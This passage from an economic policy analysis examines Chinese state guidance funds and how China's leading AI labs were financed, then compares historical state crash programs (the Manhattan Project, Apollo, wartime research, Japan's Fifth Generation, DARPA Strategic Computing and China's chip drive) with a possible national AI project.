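Chinese governments also fund companies directly, through subsidies and, increasingly, by buying shares. They buy most of these shares through guidance funds, which held about $900 billion by 2023. The funds have backed thousands of firms that describe themselves as AI companies, and private investors have often followed. But DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese laboratory, built the models that made it famous before it had any outside investors.

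### How a guidance fund works

A guidance fund usually starts with a city, province or ministry that wants to build up an industry. According to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), the government typically sets a fundraising target, puts in 20 to 30 percent of the money and looks for other investors to supply the rest. Officials call this other money "social capital", but much of it comes from state-owned companies and state-run banks rather than private investors. National auditors found in 2016 that private investors had supplied only about 15 percent of the capital in a sample of 235 funds. To attract investors, the government may give up its own interest payments or agree to cover their losses.

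Most guidance funds are limited partnerships. A general partner runs the fund and chooses its investments, and the limited partners supply the money and share the profits or losses. The general partner may be a state investment company or a professional manager, and officials often keep some say over what it buys.

Some funds buy shares in companies directly, but most of the money passes through other funds first. Suppose a city puts 2 billion yuan into a guidance fund that raises 10 billion in total. The guidance fund puts 3 billion into a venture firm's 9-billion-yuan fund, which then buys 300 million yuan of shares in a robotics company. The guidance fund supplied a third of that purchase, or 100 million yuan, and the city supplied a fifth of the 100 million. The city has therefore helped steer 300 million yuan to the company by putting in 20 million. This leverage is much of the appeal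 for officials, but the layers of funds make it hard for outsiders to tell how much state money a company has received.

### Why local governments prefer shares to subsidies

In a 2022 study of listed Chinese companies, the economists Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren found that subsidies tended to go to less productive firms, and that firms receiving more subsidies had slower productivity growth afterwards. Subsidized firms did employ more people, which may be what many officials wanted.

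A government that owns shares in a company gets some money back if the company does well. In 2009 E-Town Capital, the investment arm of a Beijing development zone, contributed land for a display factory run by BOE Technology. By 2015 E-Town had sold its stake and recovered 5 billion yuan (about $700 million), according to KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*. The industrial park that grew up around the factory employs about 20,000 people.

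Local governments also had a legal reason to switch from subsidies to investment funds. A 2014 amendment to China's Budget Law made it harder for them to borrow off the books and hand out subsidies as they liked. Officials' promotions still depended partly on economic growth, so they needed another way to support industry. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) uses the amendment as a natural experiment, comparing the cities that had relied most on subsidies, and so had to change the most, with other cities.

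After the reform, the number of state venture deals grew about 0.38 percent more in cities whose earlier subsidies had been 1 percent higher relative to their economies. Nationally, state funds' share of venture deals rose to around 40 percent by the early 2020s.

Private deals also grew more in these cities, by 0.35 percent, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as crowding in. The estimate is good evidence that private investment rose more where the reform had more effect, but it doesn't show that the state funds caused the increase. Companies that had lost their subsidies might have looked for private investors anyway.

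The results for innovation are mixed. Fewer firms started up in the more affected cities, though those that did had more capital. Patent applications did not rise. Patent grants and citation-weighted patents did, but only the increase in citation-weighted patents remains statistically significant once the researchers allow for different trends in different provinces. State funds also chose older and larger companies than private funds did, although the argument for state venture capital is that it will take risks on young firms.

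### Promised money and real money

Accounts of the funds often quote their fundraising targets, which are much larger than the sums raised. Luong and colleagues report that China had 1,741 guidance funds in early 2020, with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion). The funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan ($672 billion), or 43 percent of the target, and had not invested all of it. By the end of 2021, only about a third of the funds had made any investment.

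In 2016 the city of Guiyang, in the poor southwestern province of Guizhou, helped set up a big data fund that officials expected to attract at least 100 billion yuan. The provincial leader who had championed big data moved to another job the next year, and by 2021 the fund had no recorded investments. Local leaders get credit for announcing a fund, but their successors have little reason to maintain it.

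Luong and colleagues list other weaknesses, including duplicate funds, poor managers and a reluctance to back young companies. They still think a minority of well-run funds are useful, especially where officials tolerate some risk and leave decisions to professionals. For example, a company in the city of Weifang had developed an eight-speed automatic transmission but could not afford to mass-produce it. The city created a dedicated fund, which provided 13.2 million yuan in equity and 100 million yuan in debt for a production line.

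In that case the company already had the technology and lacked only the money to scale it up. An AI laboratory with good methods and too few chips is in a similar position, so state investment may be most likely to help frontier AI by funding scale-up.

### State money in AI companies

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces the investments of 1,863 guidance funds through up to four layers of other funds. The funds had $912 billion in capital by mid-2023, and 73 percent of the money they invested went into another fund before it reached a company.

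Beraja and colleagues identified 45,419 companies that received state money. Of these, 9,623 were AI firms, which received $184 billion between 2000 and 2023. The researchers put AI's share of the funds' investment at 23 percent. The $184 billion is only about 20 percent of the $912 billion, presumably because some of the capital never reached a company they could identify. Private venture funds put 21 percent of their money into AI, so the state funds were only slightly more focused on it.

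An "AI firm" in this study is any company whose official registration describes its business with a term such as "machine learning", "big data", "robotics" or "automation". About 1.4 million of China's 80 million registered firms and branches qualify. The definition is broad and might include a company that installs automatic parking gates.

Fewer than 1 percent of the 1.4 million firms received state money, although a Stanford summary, SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, gives the impression that all of them did. The funded firms received an average of $19 million over the whole period. DeepSeek raised more than 800 times that amount in a single funding round in October 2026. A $19 million investment can pay for a good facial recognition product or a factory robot, but not for a frontier model.

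The AI firms that state funds chose had produced, on average, a third as much AI software at the time of investment as the firms that private funds chose. Software production at the state-backed firms then grew by around 500 percent by the end of 2023, faster than at the privately backed firms.

The state-backed firms' growth looks better in percentage terms than in absolute terms because they started from so little. For example, if a state-backed firm goes from 2 products to 12 and a privately backed firm goes from 6 to 30, the state-backed firm grows faster (500 percent versus 400 percent), but the privately backed firm adds more than twice as many products. In the actual data, privately backed firms also produced more software in total.

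Of the AI firms that received both state and private money, 71 percent received state money first. Private funds were more likely to follow when a state fund had invested directly than when the state money had come through another fund, especially if the company had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors take a direct state investment as a sign that a company fits the government's plans, which is valuable information where policy decides which industries prosper.

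### Why this is not proof of cause

Beraja and colleagues describe these patterns without claiming that state money caused them. Their study has no cutoff or outside event that would separate the effect of the money from the reasons a fund chose the company. Fund managers may have seen promise that a count of software products misses, and those firms might have grown quickly without the money. Companies backed by state funds from their own city had similar earlier records to those backed by state funds from elsewhere, but later produced more software. The local funds may have chosen better companies or helped them more, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

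The order of investment is also weak evidence that state money attracted private money. Local officials often know of a local company before venture capitalists in Shanghai do, so they may simply invest first. The 71 percent figure also excludes the 57 percent of state-funded AI firms that never attracted private venture funds. Some of the data comes from voluntary disclosures by funds and companies, which probably favor successful deals.

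Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the results justify the cost, and warn that officials' discretion over the funds creates a risk of corruption.

Even if the money caused the growth, that would be evidence of catching up rather than faster progress at the frontier. State funds are spread fairly evenly across China and are overrepresented in poorer provinces, where private venture capital is scarce. Restrictions on moving within the country keep some entrepreneurs away from the big technology centers, so a local fund may reach capable people whom private investors would miss. But frontier AI depends on concentrating chips and researchers, and giving every province its own funds spreads them out.

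### What fund managers think of government money

If state money helps companies as much as the growth figures suggest, professional investors should welcome it. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) tested this with an experiment in *Investing with the Government*. In late 2019, they and Zero2IPO, a leading data provider on Chinese venture capital, surveyed 688 managers of private equity and venture funds. Each manager rated 20 made-up investors from 1 to 10 as potential sources of capital.

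The managers knew the profiles were made up, but they had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to introduce them to real investors who matched their preferences. The researchers randomly varied each profile's features, including its size, location and ties to government, and told the managers to assume the investor was already interested. Lower ratings for state investors therefore could not be due to the state investing in other industries or being harder to win over.

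Ties to government lowered an investor's rating by 0.114 points. Colonnelli and colleagues estimate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid such ties. That sounds like a strong dislike, but the average rating was about 6.4 and ratings typically varied by 2 points, so 0.114 is a small difference. The average also hides large differences between types of investors and managers:

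- Ties to the central government lowered the rating by 0.33 points, and ties to a provincial government by 0.11. Ties to a local government made no clear difference, perhaps because local officials can speed up permits and arrange tax breaks.
- Private managers accounted for all of the dislike. Managers whose own firms were partly state-owned did not mind state investors.
- The best-performing private managers disliked state investors most.

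In follow-up surveys, managers complained mainly about political interference in their investment decisions. In a reversed version of the experiment, 312 investors rated made-up fund managers. Already having government investors raised a manager's rating most. So state money puts off many good managers but attracts other investors, which fits the finding that private funds follow state funds into AI companies.

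The managers who took part were larger and more successful than average, and they choose companies rather than run them. Founders might see the matter differently, although those who want control over research have even more reason to worry about interference. Managers may also have fewer alternatives to state money than in 2019. An investment banker cited by KrASIA says the state's share of money in yuan-denominated venture funds rose from 20 percent in 2014 to 41 percent in 2023.

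Funds run by partly state-owned managers also reported lower annual returns, typically 23 percent versus 31 percent for private managers. If the best private managers avoid state money, part of this gap comes from weaker managers being more likely to accept it, rather than from the effect of the money itself. State funds might still be useful for industries that private investors ignore, but they are less likely to get the strongest teams. Managers most dislike central government money, which would presumably pay for a national AI project.

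### Who paid for the laboratories near the frontier

The funding of the leading Chinese laboratories is a more direct test. If state investment were driving China's progress toward the frontier, the laboratories should have received it before their main advances.

DeepSeek is the clearest case of private funding. Liang Wenfeng, who made a fortune running the hedge fund High-Flyer, paid for the company himself and through the fund. Its R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek did not complete its first outside fundraising until June 2026. Many people had expected the state's chip investment fund to lead the round, but Liang was the largest investor, contributing about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan. Leading the round let him keep control of the company, and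 he told investors that its only aim was to make its models more intelligent.

The other reported investors included the technology companies Tencent, NetEase and JD.com, entities linked to the battery maker CATL, and several investment funds, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). A Chinese luggage maker disclosed in July that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for about 0.8 percent of DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). The price implied a valuation of 351 billion yuan, or about 52 billion US dollars (the $67b in the headline is in Singapore dollars).

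State investors had clearly put money into DeepSeek by October 2026, when it raised nearly $16 billion more. Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Some state money may have come in June through the investment funds, but even that would be 17 months after R1, when private money had already made DeepSeek a success.

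The October funding round could still speed up DeepSeek's future work, because the company plans to spend much of the money on computing power. If state investors supplied a quarter of the round, all of it went into computing, and DeepSeek had no other money for computing, then without the state the company would have had three-quarters as much computing power. If its effective compute was otherwise growing threefold a year, the state's share would let it reach a given capability about three months sooner.

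But this assumes that nobody else would have bought the state's shares. DeepSeek had reportedly doubled its fundraising target during the talks, from 50 billion yuan to 100 billion, with Tencent and CATL among the largest prospective investors. Companies in that position can usually replace an investor, so the real speed-up was probably smaller.

Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing's Haidian district, is the best case for the view that state investment helps AI developers. In 2019 the district set up a state-owned company to invest in technology, and KrASIA lists Zhipu and another model developer, ModelBest, among its holdings. The state therefore owned part of Zhipu by 2025, well before it is known to have invested in DeepSeek. In June 2026 Zhipu had a market value of $95 billion, compared with a reported $59 billion for DeepSeek. Market value is a poor measure of a company's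 models, but state money may well have helped Zhipu survive and grow in its early years. The investor also belonged to a district government, and local governments are the kind of state investor that managers in the experiment did not mind.

Moonshot and MiniMax, valued at $30 billion and $17.7 billion at the time, raised much of their early money from venture capital firms and large technology companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba funds its own models from its business. In 2025 it pledged $53 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure, more than a quarter of what all the state funds had invested in AI firms by 2023.

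The private investors may have had some state money, since governments are now partners in many venture funds. KrASIA also reports that state-backed funds in Beijing and Shanghai have become the leading shareholders in AI startups, where funds raised in dollars used to dominate. Although that may be true of AI startups as a whole, the five companies nearest the frontier mostly got there with private money. Five companies are too few for a firm conclusion.

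DeepSeek's history shows that a Chinese laboratory can get close to the frontier without state shareholders. DeepSeek might still have got there sooner with more money in 2023, including money from the state. The state also supports these laboratories without owning shares in them, for example by training their researchers at public universities and funding chip making and data centers.

### The new national funds

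In January 2025, Beijing issued guidelines to fix some of the funds' problems. It called for performance reviews that cover longer periods, more tolerance of failed investments and easier ways to sell shares, and it told local governments to stop creating funds just to attract businesses to their area. These changes address the complaints that Luong and colleagues collected, but local officials may still worry that a failed investment will look like a loss of state assets.

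The central government has also created large funds of its own. A national AI industry fund registered in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), much of it from the state's chip investment fund. In March 2025 officials announced a national venture capital guidance fund, meant mainly for young companies, which they hope will attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. It began operating in December 2025.

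The fund's 1 trillion yuan, spread over 20 years, averages 50 billion a year across all the technologies it covers. DeepSeek alone raised about that much in June 2026 and about twice as much in October. The national AI fund's entire capital is about half of what DeepSeek raised in October. State funding on this scale could matter a great deal to a promising startup that private investors have overlooked, but it is no longer large compared with what a leading laboratory can raise.

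It is too early to measure either fund's results. One fund manager quoted by Luong and colleagues says investments in technology startups need at least five or six years before their outcomes are clear. By that estimate, it will not be clear how the first companies backed in 2025 have done until about 2030.

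## Wartime research, the atomic bomb and the Moon program

Guidance funds and fusion policy spread state support over thousands of firms, but people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI usually mean a single program with one goal and almost unlimited resources. The US government ran two famous programs of this kind. It had an atomic bomb by 1945 and landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. The programs probably brought these achievements forward by years or even decades, mainly because nobody else was going to pay for them. Private companies already spend heavily on frontier AI, so a similar program would probably save much less time.

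### The atomic bomb

Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and in 1939 others began to warn that Germany might build an atomic weapon. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval for an American bomb in January 1942 and final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the work as the Manhattan Project, which tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, three and a half years after the tentative approval.

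The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate, which covered spending only to 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In its most expensive year, the project took 0.4 percent of American output. In February 1944, congressional leaders in effect gave the War Department a blank check, though they knew almost nothing about the project.

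Nobody knew which bomb fuel the Manhattan Project could produce in time, so the Army paid for two. The project enriched uranium by three different methods at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and made plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Both fuels worked, uranium in the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and plutonium in the one dropped on Nagasaki. If one fuel had failed, the project would have lost money but not much time. Its managers deliberately kept rival approaches going within it, although people often cite the project as a reason to put all of a country's AI resources behind one effort.

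There is no good estimate of how much time the Manhattan Project saved. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, with help from spies inside the project, and Britain followed in 1952. Both countries already knew that a bomb would work. Without the project, the world would probably not have had a bomb before about 1950, which suggests that the project sped up the bomb's development by around five years or more.

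The starting conditions explain much of this. No company was trying to build a bomb, and enriched uranium had almost no commercial market. Physicists at Chicago, Berkeley and Columbia had studied fission on a small scale, partly with government money. The Army took many scientists and engineers away from other work, but not from a competing bomb project.

### The Moon landing

In May 1961, when President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing, the United States was behind the Soviet Union, which had launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into space in April 1961. Apollo 11 landed eight years later, in July 1969.

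Apollo's spending peaked at about 0.4 percent of American output in 1966, the same share as the Manhattan Project's. Estimates of 0.7 or 0.8 percent fit NASA's total budget, which *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) puts at over 0.7 percent in the mid-1960s. NASA hired private contractors for most of the work. Their workforce on it grew from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's own staff grew to only 34,300.

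Apollo probably sped up the Moon landing even more than the Manhattan Project sped up the atomic bomb. Nobody has landed on the Moon since December 1972, because no government has been willing to pay for a landing and no company has had enough reason to. Without Apollo, the first landing might have come decades later.

The program did this mostly with known science. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), the economist Shawn Kantor explained that the program did little for the wider economy because the space race sped up the development of existing ideas but did not necessarily advance knowledge. Speeding up existing ideas could still be enough to win a race, and much of the progress in AI has come from scaling up known methods.

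### The energy program

The Congressional Research Service compares the two successes with federal energy research after the 1973 oil embargo, a program people mention much less often. The government greatly increased its spending on this research, and President Carter called the effort the "moral equivalent of war".

| Program | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Average per year | Peak share of US output |
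|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion ($7 billion in 1975–1980) | 0.1% |

In its best-funded years, the energy program spent as much per year as Apollo did on average, but most observers consider it less successful. The Congressional Research Service points to two differences. The energy program had several goals that sometimes conflicted, including cheap fuel and a cleaner environment. Its customers were private companies and households, who would buy a new technology only if it beat the old ones on price. The government created a corporation in 1980 to support large synthetic fuel plants and closed it in 1986 after oil prices fell.

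Judging crash programs by the bomb and the Moon landing alone therefore considers only the two best results. The energy program is only one counterexample, though, and spending on it peaked at a much smaller share of national output.

### The wartime research office

The Manhattan Project grew out of a broader research effort. In June 1940 Roosevelt set up a committee to fund military research, and a year later he expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), under the engineer Vannevar Bush. The office worked mainly through contracts with universities and firms, signing more than 2,200 of them, worth over $9 billion in total in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

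The office's projects included radar, mass-produced penicillin and early computers. MIT, which hosted the main radar laboratory, said in 1946 that five years of work had advanced the field by 25 years. This is a rare numerical estimate of a wartime speed-up, but MIT was judging its own work. Gross and Sampat (2023) also conclude in *America, Jump-Started* that the office pushed most of its technologies well past the previous frontier. But an attempt to synthesize penicillin failed despite early enthusiasm.

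Gross and Sampat mainly studied what happened after the war. They divided American invention into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, and calculated what share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 the office had funded. They then compared how clusters with higher and lower shares grew from 1930 to 1970.

The clusters grew at similar rates before 1940. Afterwards, a cluster with twice the funded share of another had about 20 percent more patents by 1960 than its earlier record would predict, and about 30 percent more by 1970. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were filing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters the office had not funded.

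Gross and Sampat attribute this growth to agglomeration, in which firms and inventors move to a place because others in their field are already there, and learn from one another. The growth did not come mainly from the office's own contractors or from patents that cited wartime inventions, and it was about as strong in places that received little government research money after the war.

The gains came entirely from counties that were already in the top 5 percent for patents in the 1930s. Some of the gains may also have moved from other places, because clusters with little wartime funding declined after the war. Gross and Sampat did find a national effect, with patenting in the most heavily funded fields growing over 50 percent more in the United States than in Britain and France. But both countries had suffered much more from the war, which could explain part of the gap.

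The timing of the gains matters most for an AI race. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is located, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell back to their prewar level when it ended. They rose sharply again in the 1950s and were about ten times the prewar level in the 1960s. The office got radar quickly, but the growth that Gross and Sampat measured took decades. They warn that the results may not carry over to today's larger and more global research system.

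### NASA's contractors

The space program did less for the places that received its money. NASA chose capable contractors, so their industries might have grown anyway. To address this, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, the published version of their study, used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the skills a space program needs. NASA's preferences could not affect the list, since it came from the Soviet program. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already had those skills, and compared these industries with others in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

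Employment, capital and output in the favored industries grew by about 35 to 50 percent. Other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighboring counties. The growing firms did not become much more productive, even by the early 1990s. Each dollar of NASA spending added only about 30 cents to local output, compared with 60 to 80 cents for typical government spending, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works.

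Kantor and Whalley's estimate of 30 cents is uncertain, because their 2023 draft put the figure at about $1.60, similar to other government spending. But they found no sign of productivity spillovers to local firms in either version. The study covers only manufacturing and the money that went to contractors, so it could miss benefits from NASA's own laboratories or from universities. Corrado et al. (2023), in *Space exploration and economic growth*, are more optimistic about the early decades of space activity, but think it unclear whether new spending could have the same effects.

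The wartime research office may have had more lasting effects because it concentrated much of its work in university laboratories. Its effect on patenting was about twice as large in places with a leading university. By contrast, universities supplied only 1.7 percent of the people working on NASA projects in 1965. The studies also measure different outcomes, and a county can gain many patents without its factories becoming more productive.

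Both studies measure effects over decades, as the national studies of defense research do. Neither estimates how much sooner the country got radar or reached the Moon because of these programs. Their results help judge what a crash program does for an economy, but they can't show whether one would win a race that lasts a few years.

### What secrecy cost other inventors

Crash programs usually work in secret, and the best evidence of the harm this does also comes from the war. In July 1940 Congress allowed the patent office to order inventors to keep their applications secret. Inventors under an order could not publish their inventions, obtain patents or appeal, and violators later faced up to two years in prison. The patent office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly 1 in 25 applications. In radar, the share reached about 60 percent in one year.

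In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), Daniel Gross, who also wrote the study of wartime clusters with Sampat, examined how these orders affected later invention. Officials tended to choose more important inventions for secrecy, and later patents cite such inventions more often anyway. A simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would therefore make secrecy look helpful.

Gross instead made use of the government lifting most of the secrecy orders at once, in November 1945. An invention filed in 1940 might have stayed secret for about five years, while one filed in 1945 was secret for less than a year. Gross compared each with ordinary patents from the same year and field.

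Among firms without war research contracts, secret inventions filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference was clearest in patents filed three or four years after the original invention, then faded. The longer secrecy of the 1940 filings therefore seems to have prevented a generation of follow-up inventions, but the ideas were not permanently lost.

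Secrecy orders also hurt some of the firms that received them. Until at least 1960, small firms and firms without war contracts were less likely to keep patenting in fields where the government had ordered many of their inventions kept secret. Secrecy may also have delayed products, since almost none of the new chemical terms in secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs of DuPont, the country's largest chemical company.

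Gross found no detectable loss of citations for firms with war research contracts. These firms could ask permission to share secret inventions with trusted partners, and the government was their customer. The policy also kept inventions secret, as technical words from the secret patents spread through books and other patents only after the secrecy orders ended.

Gross's study misses follow-up work from before 1947, when patents began listing citations. It also leaves out Manhattan Project patents, most of which stayed secret after the war. The effect of the secrecy orders on total invention is unknown, and the fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

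### Comparing these cases with AI in 2026

Whether a crash program would work as well for AI depends partly on who leads the field when the program starts. No company was close to an atomic bomb in 1942 or a Moon landing in 1961, so the government could build the field around its own program. Private companies now build the best AI models. A national program could still rely on private companies, as NASA did when contractors employed about 90 percent of the people working for it. But the government was the only customer for a lunar lander, so its contractors had little choice about the terms. AI companies have other customers and can refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's.

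The second difference is that AI already attracts heavy private investment, while the bomb and the Moon landing had almost none to displace. An AI program that took 0.4 percent of today's American output would cost roughly $125 billion a year. This would add a lot to what technology companies already spend, but the relative increase would be far smaller than in the earlier programs, which started from almost zero. The analogy would be stronger in a country with little private investment in AI, or if investors lost confidence and the government kept paying.

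The goals were also clearer, because it was easy to tell whether a bomb had exploded or astronauts had landed on the Moon. The goal of building "the most capable general-purpose AI" keeps shifting and has no agreed endpoint, and much of a model's value depends on what private customers do with it, as in the energy program. A government could choose a more definite goal, such as building a computing cluster of a given size by a given date. That would be an engineering task much like Apollo, and is probably where a state could help most. But reaching the target would not guarantee a better model, because researchers might use the cluster badly or find a method that needs less computing power.

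The best argument for the analogy is that the wartime government could move scarce people and materials to the projects it cared about most. Copper was short, so the Army borrowed more than 13,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to make electromagnets for Oak Ridge. Scientists were scarcer than money for the wartime research office. A government today could similarly direct chips and electricity to one project, perhaps faster than a company could buy them.

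An AI project differs from these programs because it would mostly take its inputs from companies already working on AI. The real gain would come from ending duplicate work and moving chips from serving customers to research and training. Reassignment also sets back other work. American patent applications fell by nearly half by 1943 as the country turned to war production, although many inventors were also serving in the military.

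Secrecy could help or hurt an AI project, depending on who is inside it. AI companies already hide many methods from one another, so ideas might spread faster among the leading laboratories if a project let them share freely. The wartime contractors who could share inventions suffered no measurable loss. But startups, universities and foreign researchers, some of whom produce methods that the leading companies use, would be outside. A delay of three or four years in follow-up work, like the one Gross found, would cover many generations of AI models. Secrecy might not protect the lead for long either, since Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb before the Americans had tested it.

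## State programs aimed at computing, chips and AI

Ambitious government programs in computing and AI are a closer guide to frontier AI than the bomb or the Moon landing. In the 1980s Japan and the United States each spent heavily on machine intelligence and did not achieve it. Japan had done much better with memory chips, where the companies already knew what they wanted to make. China has been attempting something similar with advanced chips on a far larger scale. Its best AI models have trailed the American ones by an average of about seven months, but state-funded chips and data centers seem to explain little of that performance so far.

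### Japan's memory chips

In 1976 Japan's trade ministry persuaded five rival electronics companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) to work together on manufacturing the next generations of chips. The companies feared that IBM was about to leave them behind. Over four years the consortium spent about 70 billion yen, roughly 40 percent of it public money. Its members shared a laboratory for problems they all had, such as printing finer patterns on silicon. They did most of the other research in their own laboratories and then competed to sell the results.

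By the mid-1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips. The consortium probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because Japanese firms had already won a large share of the market for the previous generation of chips by 1980 and spent heavily on their own factories.

### The Fifth Generation project

The ministry's next big project, Fifth Generation Computer Systems, was much more ambitious. It began in 1982 and aimed to build computers that could reason, understand speech and answer questions in ordinary language. The government funded it with about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million) over ten years.

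Companies lent researchers to a new central institute, which committed to logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given a family tree and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can list everyone's grandparents. The institute also built special machines that ran such programs on hundreds of processors at once.

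The machines worked, and by 1992 they ran at roughly the speed the planners wanted. But ordinary computers had improved so quickly that they could run the same programs cheaply, and logical rules were poorly suited to the vagueness of speech and everyday knowledge. The companies made few products from the research. In 1992 the ministry gave the software away, and follow-up work continued until March 1995.

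Researchers disagree about whether the project failed. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics judge it by the wrong standard, because the government meant it as basic research for the international community, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. Odagiri et al. (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, also treat it as a test of whether a consortium can do basic research. This defense is only partly convincing, since the original plans promised intelligent systems that would serve the whole economy. Nakamura also later worked at a research institute attached to the trade ministry.

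The patent evidence covers Japanese consortia in general. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why*, Sakakibara and Lee Branstetter measured how many patents companies filed in a consortium's target technologies before, during and after they took part. Consortia did better when members had more to learn from one another and when they focused on basic research. They did worse when members sold competing products, but that effect was weak.

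The two famous cases don't fit these averages well. The memory chip companies were direct rivals and were working on manufacturing, yet people remember their consortium as a success. The Fifth Generation project did basic research and disappointed. One explanation is that patents measure research output, whereas people remember the products. Another is that the Fifth Generation project chose one technical approach at the start and kept to it for ten years, a risk that an average across many consortia won't show.

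The averages give mixed evidence about a merger of AI laboratories, since the laboratories could learn a lot from one another but sell very similar products.

Japan's Fifth Generation project had a large effect on other governments. It was part of the reason Britain started its Alvey program and Europe its $5.6 billion ESPRIT program. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, a sympathetic assessment, Treleaven thinks the project's main effect outside Japan was to change how governments organized research. Before it, European companies and universities had very little contact. Treleaven thinks the most valuable part of the project was the planning, which brought Japan's experts together to agree on where computing was going.

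Japan's rivals were therefore responding to an announcement when they spent billions to match a program whose technical approach turned out to be wrong. The same could happen in an AI race.

### Strategic Computing

The American military started its own program, the Strategic Computing Initiative, in 1983, and its supporters cited the Japanese project to win money from Congress. Over the next ten years, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent about $1 billion more on computing than it otherwise would have, with the goal of developing machine intelligence. The initiative funded everything from chips and parallel computers to AI software at the same time.

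DARPA also chose three military applications to drive the research: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. In 1985 the vehicle followed a road at about walking pace. None of the three became the thinking machine the plan described, and in 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office sharply cut AI funding. By 1993 a high-performance computing program had replaced the original program.

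In their history of the program, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman conclude that it produced important technology but never solved the problem of coordination. The plan needed better chips, faster computers and smarter software to arrive at roughly the same time, but research doesn't keep to such a schedule. A critic could argue instead that the program failed mainly because it was too early, and that no amount of coordination would have worked because the computers of the 1980s were far too slow for the methods that eventually succeeded.

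The program had some useful results. It supported early parallel computers, which split a calculation among thousands of processors, as AI training does today. It also paid for speech recognition research in which competing laboratories tested their systems on the same recordings and compared scores. AI researchers still measure progress in a similar way. These benefits took decades to reach products, a delay that studies of public research usually find.

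Strategic Computing is the closest precedent for a military program aimed directly at AI, but it is a poor guide to a program started in 2026, because developers now know that more computing power and data make models better and can plan around that. The companies in the Japanese chip consortium also knew what would make their chips better and could plan around it.

### China's chip drive

China's national chip fund has raised a total of nearly $100 billion in three rounds (139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024), and local governments have added more. The fund buys shares in companies across the industry, including SMIC, the country's largest contract chip maker. China aimed to make 70 percent of the chips it uses by 2025 but fell far short.

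Some of the spending went badly wrong. A chip factory project in Wuhan with a planned budget of over 100 billion yuan collapsed before it made any chips, and in 2022 Chinese investigators detained several of the people who had run the national fund.

The drive has nevertheless produced advanced chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC, which many outsiders had thought a company without access to the best equipment could not make. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them and export controls bar their sale to China. Instead, it uses older machines and exposes some layers several times.

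Each extra manufacturing step can ruin some of the chips. If a process adds 20 steps and 98 percent of the chips survive each one, only about two-thirds survive them all. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the share of working chips in Huawei's newest AI processors had risen from about 20 percent to nearly 40 percent. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some of Huawei's early supply came from TSMC in Taiwan, through an intermediary that ordered the parts.

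The attempt to build an EUV machine is the part of the drive that most resembles a crash program. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype earlier that year. The prototype could generate the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

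*The Power of Innovation* (Kennedy 2026), a study for the think tank CSIS, sorts Chinese industries by whether they succeeded and whether they disrupted the world market. It classes electric vehicles as a "disruptive success" and advanced semiconductors as a "disruptive failure", meaning that state support has distorted the global industry but achieved little success. Kennedy also describes China's effort to make ballpoint pen tips. The government gave producers over $20 million, and in 2017 a state steel company announced that it had mastered the process, but Chinese imports of pen tips were still growing in 2023.

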